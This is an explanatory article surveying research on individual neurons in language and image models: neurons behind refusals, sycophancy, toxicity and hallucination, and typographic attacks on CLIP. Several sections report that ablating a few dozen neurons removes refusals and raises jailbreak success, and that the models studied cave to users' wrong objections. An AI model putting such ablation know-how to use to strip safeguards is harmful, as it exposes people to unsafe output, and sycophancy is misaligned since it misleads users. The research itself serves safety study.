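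In Qwen3-4B, the researchers kept the top 50 of 350,208 neurons, or 0.014%. All 50 are in the last seven of the model's 36 layers. Of these, 28 have output vectors that favour compliant first words. Liu's team describes these 28 neurons as suppressing compliance, which is possible because a gated neuron's activation can be negative.

Removing the 50 neurons reduced the gap by 64% on the requests the researchers had used to find them, and by 57% on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. When the researchers copied the original 50 neurons' values from harmful requests into six harmless ones, the model refused all six.

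Yet removing the neurons rarely made the model's answers harmful. On 520 requests from the AdvBench dataset, the removal changed the form of 80% of the answers. The most common change, in 57% of cases, was from a stock refusal to a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, often followed by a discussion of the legal consequences. Only three of the 520 answers were harmful, and all three included a disclaimer. The warnings persisted even when the researchers removed 500 neurons.

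Another result in the same study is hard to reconcile with this. When Liu and colleagues removed the same 50 neurons and tested the original requests, 12 of 14 refusals changed to answers they counted as compliant. Answers in this test were at most 60 tokens long. One possible explanation is that any short answer without a refusal counted as compliant, including the beginning of a warning.

Refusals of different kinds of harm seem to depend on partly different neurons. When the researchers repeated the search with requests about suicide, 66% of the neurons were the same as before, but the highest-ranked neuron of the general set was no longer among the top 500. Removing the general set changed seven of 17 answers about suicide from unclear to a refusal.

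### Differences between model families

The effect varied widely between models. On one set of requests, removing the top 50 neurons reduced the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B.

Liu's team explains much of this with a ratio that compares what the last layer adds in favour of refusal with what is already in the residual stream when it reaches that layer. If most of the signal has already arrived, removing late neurons can't do much. Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for about 81% of the variation in how well ablation worked. It doesn't explain everything, because Llama-3.2-3B has a slightly higher ratio than Qwen3-4B but ablation affects it less.

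A weak effect may also mean that the method chose the wrong neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the top 50 neurons ranked by gradients reduced the gap by 49%, compared with 34% in the same test for neurons ranked by the researchers' own score. On Qwen3-4B, the researchers' score did better. These numbers alone therefore don't show that refusal is more spread out in Llama than in Qwen.

Liu and colleagues applied the same score to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B and found influential neurons for only two, refusal and resistance to false claims. For the other six, including recalling facts and choosing a language, removing the 50 highest-ranked neurons had no measurable effect. The researchers suggest that small sets of MLP neurons control a behaviour when safety training works against what the model learned earlier from ordinary text and most of that opposition occurs in MLP layers, but this is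 still a guess because there are only two positive cases.

### Neurons that make a model doubt a claim

Resistance to false claims is the opposite of *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. Liu's team tested it most closely in Qwen3.5-2B. They asked the model 30 factual questions, and after each correct answer the user objected and proposed a wrong one. The model gave in on 36.7% of the questions, but on none of them after the researchers removed 20 neurons.

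The change that seemed to cure sycophancy also stopped the model from correcting false claims in a user's first message. In a separate test, the unmodified model corrected 51.5% of 200 such claims, but it corrected none after the researchers removed ten of the neurons.

Liu and colleagues attribute both results to the neurons making the model doubt what it has just read. This helps when the user has made a false claim, but hurts when the model has just given a correct answer. An engineer who tested only the conversations with objections would have concluded that removing the neurons made the model more truthful.

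Doubling the activations of ten neurons had the opposite effect, raising the share of false claims that the model corrected from 52% to 88%. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 49% to 63%. Multiplying the activations by five made the text less coherent. If the explanation is right, doubling them could also make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, so an engineer would need to test for that before using this method.

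The neurons seem to affect how an answer begins more than they affect the model's factual knowledge. When asked to confirm that the capital of France is London, the unmodified model answered no. With ten neurons removed, its answer began with yes, but then stated that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France.

### Refusing text and refusing images

Many chatbots also accept images, and a harmful image can lead a model to answer a request that it would refuse as text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same neurons are behind refusals of harmful text and harmful images in ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

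The researchers labelled requests by whether the model refused them, keeping the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered. They trained probes on these examples to narrow about a million candidate neurons per model to roughly 2,000. They then replaced a candidate's activation with its average on harmless requests and measured how much the probability of a first word that signals refusal fell. They kept a neuron only if its effect was significantly larger than the effects of 300 control neurons.

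A search like this can miss backup neurons, as happened in the experiment on the word after "an". The researchers therefore fixed the neurons they had found at their average activations on harmless requests and searched again, for three rounds in all. The first round found 38–78% of each model's final set, so a single search can miss more than half of the neurons involved.

They found between 48 and 130 text safety neurons per model. Switching these off lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from another source. On a larger set of plainly harmful requests, the rate fell by an average of 43 points, ranging from 8 in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. In Gemma-4-31B, switching off 123 neurons lowered the rate by 27 points, although Liu's team had found no effect in a Gemma 4 model. Different search methods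 can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a model family has such neurons.

Li and colleagues looked for image safety neurons by pairing each harmful image with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. They found between zero and nine neurons per model. Two models had none. One of them hardly ever refused these requests, so its result means little. The other, Gemma-4-31B, refused more than 90% of them, but no single neuron passed the test.

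The few image neurons found were mostly specific to the images used in the search. With other images, switching these neurons off sometimes lowered the refusal rate and sometimes raised it. Switching off the text neurons, however, lowered the refusal rate for harmful images by an average of 20 percentage points. The models may partly convert images into the representations they use for text. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 58% of requests with a harmful picture but 89% when the image contained the harmful content as written words.

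The researchers also removed whole directions from Qwen2.5-VL's internal state. Removing the 50 directions that best separate harmful from harmless images cut refusals by 53 points, compared with 25 points for random directions. With text, the effect barely grew after the first five directions, so they conclude that text safety is concentrated in about five. But removing 100 text directions cut refusals by only 7 points, which could also mean that the method missed most of what drives refusals of text.

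### Training selected neurons for other languages

Models often refuse less reliably in languages that are rare in their training data. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 6% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Bengali. Several studies try to close such gaps by training only the safety neurons.

Zhao's team found that the safety neurons for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese usually overlap by less than 30%, and took this to mean that safety doesn't carry over between languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) suggest that the shared neurons can carry safety between languages and that training could enlarge the overlap. They searched only the attention layers, again counting rows and columns as neurons. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons that mattered most for jailbreak prompts and discarded any that were also in the top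 3% for ordinary requests.

Removing each language's own safety neurons raised Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate from 15.6% to 41.5%, while removing random neurons left it about the same. Removing only the safety neurons that a language shares with English raised the rate in languages other than English from 18.1% to 27.6%. This second rise is less than half as large as the first, although the researchers call the two effects comparable. Refusals in these languages therefore probably also depend on safety neurons that aren't shared with English.

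For the training, they translated 802 English jailbreak prompts and safe answers into other languages and updated only the English safety neurons, which hold just over 0.5% of the parameters. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on MLP neurons in models that accept images, with ten languages. They selected neurons that write strongly to the residual stream on harmful inputs but not on harmless ones, and changed less than 0.03% of the parameters.

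Both studies also gave the same training to random neurons. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over several languages.

| Study | Model and test | Before | Random neurons trained | Selected neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks | 31.5 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, jailbreaks | 10.9 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, jailbreaks | 19.9 | 19.5 | 8.8 |
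| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, harm mainly in the image | 30.7 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, harm mainly in the text | 19.6 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

The choice of neurons mattered in Qwen3-8B, where training random ones achieved almost nothing. In Qwen3-VL-8B, training random neurons gave about 94% of the improvement for images and 87% for text, so most of the gain came from the training examples. This is surprising because, in the ablation test, removing the selected neurons raised the attack success rate for harmful text from 19.6% to 58.4%, while removing random neurons raised it only to 20.7%. Evidently, a model can also learn to refuse through neurons that its existing refusals don't depend on.

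Training only a few neurons may still help preserve a model's other abilities. Shi's team compared their method with LoRA, a common finetuning method that trains small added matrices. LoRA lowered one model's score on a test of image understanding from 47.1 to 30.0, while training only the selected neurons raised it to 51.0. That advantage could come simply from changing fewer weights, which training random neurons would also do. The selective training caused little over-refusal. Afterward, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 98% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 100%.

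The training also helped in languages it left out. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without any Bengali examples, the success rate of attacks in Bengali fell from 66% to 13% on one set of prompts and from 73% to 15% on another. This supports their idea of a bridge between languages, though they don't report the same test on random neurons for comparison.

Models that reason in writing before they answer can also fail by reasoning safely and then answering unsafely, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ACTR*. With Qwen3-8B, this happened for less than 0.4% of English jailbreak prompts in one collection and 6.7% of the same prompts in Nepali. Giving the model the better reasoning it had written for the English version of the prompt hardly changed the average attack success rate in six other languages, which went from 16.1% to 16.0%. The models apparently detected the danger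 but made too little use of that when they answered.

Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons through which a model's reasoning affects its answer. They selected attention neurons that were among the most important for the answer when the model reasoned first, but not when it answered directly. They then trained only these neurons, rewarding the model when its reasoning and its answer were equally safe. Unsafe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer would also earn this reward, but on average the training did not push the models in that direction. They report that attacks succeeded less often than with the other methods they tested, including in languages left out of the training, and that the models refused few harmless requests.

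### Why the counts differ

These studies report anywhere from 48 to 20,000 safety neurons, and some give only a percentage. The table compares how the studies arrived at their figures.

| Study | What counts as a neuron | How it selects | How it tests | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MLP hidden unit | Activation changes most with safety training | Copies values into a less safe model | 20,000 (2.9–5.7%) |
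| Zhao and colleagues | Row or column of any weight matrix | Affects its layer's output on every harmful request | Removal; training only these | Under 1% of parameters |
| Liu and colleagues | MLP hidden unit | Coupling to refusing first words × change in activation | Removal; copying into harmless requests | 50 (0.014%) |
| Li and colleagues | One entry of an MLP's gate, up or output values, or of attention's output | Probe, then a larger effect on the first word than control neurons | Replacement with harmless average | 48–130 for text, 0–9 for images |
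| Zhang and colleagues, on languages | Row or column of an attention matrix | Important for jailbreaks but not for ordinary requests | Removal; training only these | About 0.5% of parameters |
| Shi and colleagues | MLP hidden unit | Writes strongly on harmful but not harmless inputs | Removal; training only these | At most 3% of each layer |
| Zhang and colleagues, on reasoning | Row or column of an attention matrix | Important with reasoning but not without it | Removal; training only these | A fixed share of the ranking, minus overlaps |

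Most of these counts depend largely on where the researchers set the cutoff. Chen's team stopped at 20,000 neurons because that was enough to restore most of the safety-trained model's behaviour, and Liu's team stopped at 50 because the effect levelled off at about 37. A method that takes the top 3% will select neurons in any model, even one that never refuses. Only Li and colleagues used a statistical test to determine how many to keep, which is why they could find none for images in two models.

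Studies also count different units. A study that counts rows and columns of weight matrices can count one gated MLP neuron three times. A percentage of all parameters isn't comparable with a percentage of MLP neurons.

The number of neurons needed depends even more on the behaviour being tested. A few dozen neurons near the end of a model may be enough to change the first word of an answer, but making an unsafe model write whole answers like a safe one is a much bigger task. Creating a behaviour can also take more neurons than preventing it, if several have to be active together.

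The choice of measure also affects where researchers find the neurons. Zhao's team measured changes in a layer's output and found that safety depends on the early layers, up to about halfway through the model. Li's team found most text safety neurons in the middle layers. Liu's team measured the direct effect on the first word, and neurons near the end of a model affect words most directly.

Despite these differences, the ablation results agree that refusal can depend on a small part of a model.

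### The decision to refuse or its wording

A neuron can make a model say "Sorry" without making it withhold dangerous information. The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B seem to control mostly the wording of refusals, since without them the model usually replaced its stock refusal with a warning. The method favours neurons that affect wording because it ranks them by their effect on the first word. When Liu and colleagues used a completely different word to represent refusal, only 30% of the selected neurons were the same. If the neurons controlled the decision to refuse, the choice of word should have mattered less.

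Li and colleagues tested whether switching off the neurons stops the model from refusing or mostly changes its wording. They scored the same answers twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once by asking GPT-4o whether the model had refused. They then divided the change in the refusal rate judged by GPT-4o by the change in the rate of stock phrases. If switching off the neurons lowers the rate of stock phrases by 50 percentage points but the refusal rate by only 5, the ratio is 0.1, and the neurons mostly affect wording. A ratio near 1 means that real refusals disappear about as often as the phrases do.

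Across the ten models, the ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88, so the same procedure finds neurons that mainly affect wording in some models and neurons that affect the decision in others. Researchers therefore can't rely on keyword-based results alone. For example, Zhao's 87% attack success rate for Llama 2 may include many answers that contained nothing dangerous.

Other results are harder to explain by wording alone. Zhang's study of languages used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer served the harmful purpose. Removing the selected attention neurons still more than doubled the rate of answers that did so in Qwen3-8B. Chen's team rated the harmfulness of whole answers and found large differences when they copied neurons' values.

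Attention may contribute more to the decision whether to refuse, and late MLP neurons more to how the model expresses it. Liu's team found some support for this when they compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after chat training. All the largest weight changes were in attention layers, and none were in the 50 neurons that their method selected. They suggest that the training changed attention so that it sends a signal through MLP neurons that already existed. Nobody has yet tested this split between attention and MLP neurons by applying both kinds of search to one model and judging the answers in the same way.

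The distinction matters when using these neurons as an alarm. If the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B are strongly active, the model is probably about to give a stock refusal. If they are not, it may be about to either comply or warn the user that the request is illegal.

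## Neurons linked to false statements and toxic text

Safety neurons help a model withhold harmful text, but other researchers look for neurons that make a model produce unwanted text, such as insults or invented facts. They usually train a probe to tell bad outputs from good ones, then use it to find neurons that might be responsible. In the best-known study of each problem, the neurons carried information about the behaviour, but later tests gave little support to the idea that the behaviour depends mainly on them.

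### Toxic text before and after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside GPT-2 medium, already an old model, when training makes it less abusive. They trained a probe on more than 500,000 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, then picked the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. The most similar neurons mostly raise the scores of swear words and insults.

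They then trained the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method that uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt. One is preferred (here, the non-toxic one) and the other rejected:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p₊ / r₊) − ln(p₋ / r₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected text, r₊ and r₋ are the original model's probabilities for them, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected text. DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.21 on prompts chosen to provoke abuse.

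The weights barely changed, including those of the toxic neurons, but the toxic neurons' activations fell. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, away from the patterns that trigger these neurons. Most of the earlier neurons' output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to this shift. These changes still contributed to the shift because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of the neuron's output.

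When Lee's team multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.46. They concluded that DPO bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, which could help explain why jailbreaks work.

The reversal shows that the toxic neurons can still produce abuse when driven hard enough, but not that DPO made the model less toxic by quieting them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took four models without DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activations after DPO. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

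Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more. Copying the new values of all the neurons that contributed less lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more. This was likely to work because it left out the changes that increased toxicity.

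In a better test, which used no values from the DPO-trained model, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of each neuron's output vector. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though their text matched real Wikipedia sentences somewhat less well. Monitoring only the toxic neurons in Llama would therefore miss nearly everything DPO does to make the model less abusive.

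Some researchers now try to remove a model's underlying ability to produce toxic text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains a model until a classifier can no longer use the model's activations at each token to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones.

### H-Neurons

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate. They asked six models questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers, and sampled ten answers to each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer. They then used GPT-4o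 to mark the tokens in each response that gave the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".

For every neuron and token, they calculated how much the neuron contributed to its layer's output:

contribution = size of activation × length of output vector / length of the layer's whole MLP output

A neuron with an activation of −0.5 and an output vector of length 2 has a contribution of 0.05 when the layer's output has length 20. An activation of +0.5 gives the same result, so this measure doesn't distinguish positive from negative activations.

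Each response gave two sets of contributions, one averaged over the answer tokens and one over the other tokens. Gao's team trained a classifier to separate the answer tokens of false responses from everything else. The other tokens were there to stop it from choosing neurons that are active throughout a response, and the correct answers to stop it from choosing neurons that fire on any factual claim. Training minimised this sum:

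prediction error + λ × (sum of the weights' absolute values)

The second term is an *L1 penalty*, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons. The researchers chose the λ that gave the best combination of accuracy on new answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This favoured neurons that a model can lose without much harm. They called the neurons with positive weights *H-Neurons*.

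The table shows how often the classifiers were right on new questions, where guessing would score 50%. Figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
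| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. Gao and colleagues describe the detection as robust across all the settings, but with Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than guessing on these questions. Randomly chosen neurons also did better than guessing in nearly every case, so some of the signal is spread widely through the models.

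### Turning the H-Neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and counted how often the models went along with four things they should have resisted: questions with a false premise (one asked about a cat's feathers), passages containing false claims, objections to correct answers, and jailbreaks.

The models generally went along more often as the factor rose, by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. Going from fully off to triple strength therefore raised the rate by 7 to 9 points on average. The rise wasn't always steady. For example, Gemma-3-4B gave in to objections more often at first and then less often.

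The researchers concluded that H-Neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy the user even when that means being untruthful or unsafe. On this view, a model that invents an answer is complying with the expectation that it give one. If so, these neurons differ from the ones in Liu's sycophancy experiments, whose removal made a model resist objections but also stopped it from correcting false claims.

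This reading calls for caution. Gao's team selected the neurons using false answers to plain factual questions, but none of the four tests measures such answers. In the test with false passages, the prompt asks for an answer based on the passage, so an answer that follows the passage is arguably correct. The main results also don't compare scaling H-Neurons with scaling random neurons.

To find out when H-Neurons arise, the researchers applied the same classifiers to the *base models*, the versions pretrained on ordinary text but not yet trained for chat. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers did better than guessing in all six base models, and both Mistral models scored above 0.86 on TriviaQA.

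Chat training had also changed the H-Neurons' up weights and output vectors less than those of most other neurons. In Mistral Small, the average H-Neuron had changed less than about 97% of all neurons did, though in some models the figure was not far above 50%. Gao and colleagues argue that pretraining creates these neurons because it rewards fluent text whether or not the text is true. The evidence supports this for the signal that predicts hallucinations, but they did not scale the neurons in the base models, so the over-compliance could still come from chat training.

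### Why a short list doesn't mean a small mechanism

An L1 penalty produces a short list of neurons even when many carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B always have identical activations. Only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, so weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally accurate. The L1 penalty is also the same for all three, so nothing in the training favours one over another. Lecture notes by Patrick Breheny of the University of Iowa also describe the equal split as only one possible solution. An *L2 penalty*, which adds up the squared weights, is 1 for the first two choices and 0.5 for the third, so it favours the equal split.

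Real neurons are rarely identical, but a small difference can make the choice look more meaningful than it is. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. In one sample of answers, A's correlation with hallucination is 0.60 and B's is 0.59. For a simple linear classifier with all values on a standard scale and λ = 0.2, the calculation is:

weight of A = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

what is left for B to explain = 0.59 − 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.198

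B gets a nonzero weight only if the second number is above λ. That number is just below 0.2, so B's weight is exactly zero and only A is on the list. If another few hundred answers happened to swap the two correlations, only B would be on it. An L2 penalty of the same strength would give A and B weights of 0.30 and 0.25, which reflect their similarity much better.

If fifty neurons carry nearly the same signal, the list might include only one of them. A reader could conclude that this neuron is solely responsible for the behaviour, but switching it off would leave the other forty-nine in place.

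### The 2026 re-examination

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether this had happened with H-Neurons. They repeated the search in Gemma-3-4B and its medical version, MedGemma-4B, separately for TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (general questions from the web).

Cavus and colleagues replicated the detection result. In Gemma, classifiers with at most nine neurons each reached an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. They say the first two results exceed the original ones, but they compare a gain in AUROC over guessing with Gao's gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different quantity.

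They also switched the selected neurons off and measured the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma-4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

Both drops from the unchanged model are statistically significant, and intervening on random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce them. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the identified neurons have a causal effect. The effect is small, though, and in MedGemma, intervening on the random neurons raised accuracy by more than intervening on the identified ones lowered it.

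The drop is also unexpected, because switching off neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. One possible reason is that Cavus's team kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, while Gao's kept only those with positive weights. A neuron with a negative weight contributes more when the model isn't hallucinating, so removing it could lower accuracy. Removing the neurons may also have damaged the models in general, which Cavus's team did not test.

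The comparison with random neurons is one of five diagnostics they recommend for any study of this kind. Three others test whether the list of selected neurons is arbitrary. The first looks for unselected neurons that closely track a selected one. The second repeats the search on five resampled versions of the training data and measures how much the lists overlap. The overlap score for two lists is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two lists of ten that share six neurons score 6/14, or 0.43. The third replaces the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty and counts how many of the selected neurons still rank at the top. The table gives the results for Gemma.

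| Diagnostic | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | Over about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Overlap between lists from resampled data | Under 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons still at the top with an L2 penalty | Under 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Every result is a warning sign, although the cutoffs are rules of thumb. The first diagnostic would be more informative if it compared the selected neurons with random ones, because among almost 350,000 neurons a random one may often have a close partner too. Even if so, that wouldn't support the claim that the selected neurons are special, because a short list is just as arbitrary if most neurons have near-copies.

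The last diagnostic compares neuron lists from different question sets and models. No neuron was on all three of Gemma's lists. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. Yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, so the neurons on two lists with no overlap can carry much the same signal.

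Neuron L16/N4146 was on Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists and on MedGemma's BioASQ list. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further tests, but it may only represent a group of similar neurons.

Their lists are also much shorter than Gao's, which had about 35 neurons for the same Gemma model. The diagnostics are therefore better evidence about the method than about the original neurons, and they cover only one model family.

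### Other searches for the same kind of neuron

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied Gao's method to six kinds of task in five models. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the task they were trained on and 0.56 on other tasks. Some did far worse than guessing, including one trained on computer code that scored 0.21 on moral judgements. The tasks differ from each other much more than Cavus's three sets of questions do. They include judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting security flaws in code, where a wrong answer is a mistake but not obviously a hallucination.

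Vaddi and Vaddi also set the selected neurons to zero in three of the models, which changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points. They suggest that the neurons are useful markers of hallucination but do little to cause it. Gao's over-compliance results could still be right, because they concern different behaviour.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Truth Neurons*. They found neurons linked to truthful answers on one benchmark, and suppressing these neurons also lowered performance on other benchmarks. They inferred that the neurons encode truthfulness regardless of subject. Lower performance alone can't establish that, because suppressing neurons that a model needs to answer any question would also lower its scores.

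*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) directly compares selection methods on another task, recognising AI-written text. The study selected BERT neurons with an L1 penalty and by testing each neuron separately, and the two lists were largely different. On text from four of the AI models tested, removing the 58 to 74 neurons chosen with the L1 penalty lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, while removing the 238 to 784 chosen separately lowered it by 0.5 to 6.9 points. The researchers prefer the L1 list because it is shorter and easier to interpret. But if removing the neurons on that list makes almost no difference, other neurons must carry the same information.

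Researchers can make the selection less arbitrary. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for neurons behind invented references in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They combined L1 and L2 penalties, repeated the search on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons selected more than 60% of the time. This left 30 to 224 neurons for each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors. However, the method can miss a signal that is present in every run. If two interchangeable neurons carry that signal and each is selected half the time, neither passes the 60% threshold.

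Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76% to 83%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 18% to 24%. Accuracy fell for the year and the publication venue. Each test covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four cut correct titles to 5%, but it also cut correct author lists to zero, so it may simply have disrupted the model.

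### What one study can establish

Researchers can easily miss an arbitrary selection of neurons when all their results depend on one list. Gao's team showed that their list predicts false answers to new questions and that scaling the neurons on it changes behaviour, but both results would look the same if a dozen other lists worked equally well. Cavus's team discovered the problem by remaking the list with different samples, a different penalty and different questions. Because they also replicated the detection result, their work supports the claim that the signal exists but weakens the claim that it belongs to particular neurons.

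Someone who wants to detect hallucinations can use any list of neurons that predicts them on the questions they care about. But an auditor who plans to delete the listed neurons, or to check whether later training has changed them, needs to know that no other neurons play the same role. Cavus and colleagues propose a test they have not yet run, which is to switch off unselected neurons whose activity closely correlates with that of the selected ones. If this changed the model's answers as much as switching off the selected neurons does, there would be no reason to call the selected ones the hallucination neurons.

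## Shortcuts, confusions and planted triggers in image models

Mistakes by image classifiers are easy to identify compared with those of chatbots, because each photograph has a known correct label. It can be hard to judge whether a chatbot has really refused a request or invented a fact, and therefore to test which neurons are responsible. Researchers have used neurons to study three weaknesses of image classifiers: words written in a picture can mislead them, they may rely on irrelevant details such as a ruler beside a mole, and an attacker may have planted a hidden trigger during training.

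### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

In 2005, neuroscientists described neurons in the human brain that responded to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the person's written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP processes images and text in separate parts. The multimodal neurons are in the image part, so they respond to words only when the words appear in the picture. One neuron fires on Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him, real spiders and the written word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in the older model InceptionV1 fires on photographs of faces but hardly at all on drawings or text.

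Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic but had meanings that each made sense, and they couldn't make sense of the other 6%. With so few neurons checked, the true share of interpretable ones could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Some polysemantic neurons responded to superficially linked things, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These neurons look much like the offshoots that Cammarata, who worked on this study, described five years later.

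OpenAI's researchers also looked at weaker activations, which many studies ignore. A neuron for East Africa fires most strongly on flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are far more common, seem to be mostly about people's ethnicity. A label based only on the top images would have missed this more sensitive association. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, lists other worrying associations, including a "Middle East" neuron linked to terrorism and a neuron that fires on both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

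An engineer could search for such neurons before releasing a model, but finding none would not prove that the model lacks the concept. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI could not find a San Francisco neuron in it.

### Why a written label changes the answer

A simple classifier built on CLIP scores each class by multiplying neurons' activations by weights and adding the results. Suppose the score for "piggy bank" is 2 × finance neuron + 1 × pig neuron, and the score for "poodle" is 3 × dog neuron. A photograph of a poodle activates the dog neuron at 2 and the others at 0, so "poodle" wins 6 to 0. If someone writes dollar signs across the photograph and the finance neuron rises to 4, "piggy bank" wins 8 to 6. A given activation adds the same amount to the score whether an object or writing caused it.

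The weights and activations here are invented, but CLIP does have a finance neuron that fires on both piggy banks and "$$$", and writing "$$$" on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed by writing a short text in the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of photographs whose classification changed to the intended wrong class.

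| Text | Wrong class | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

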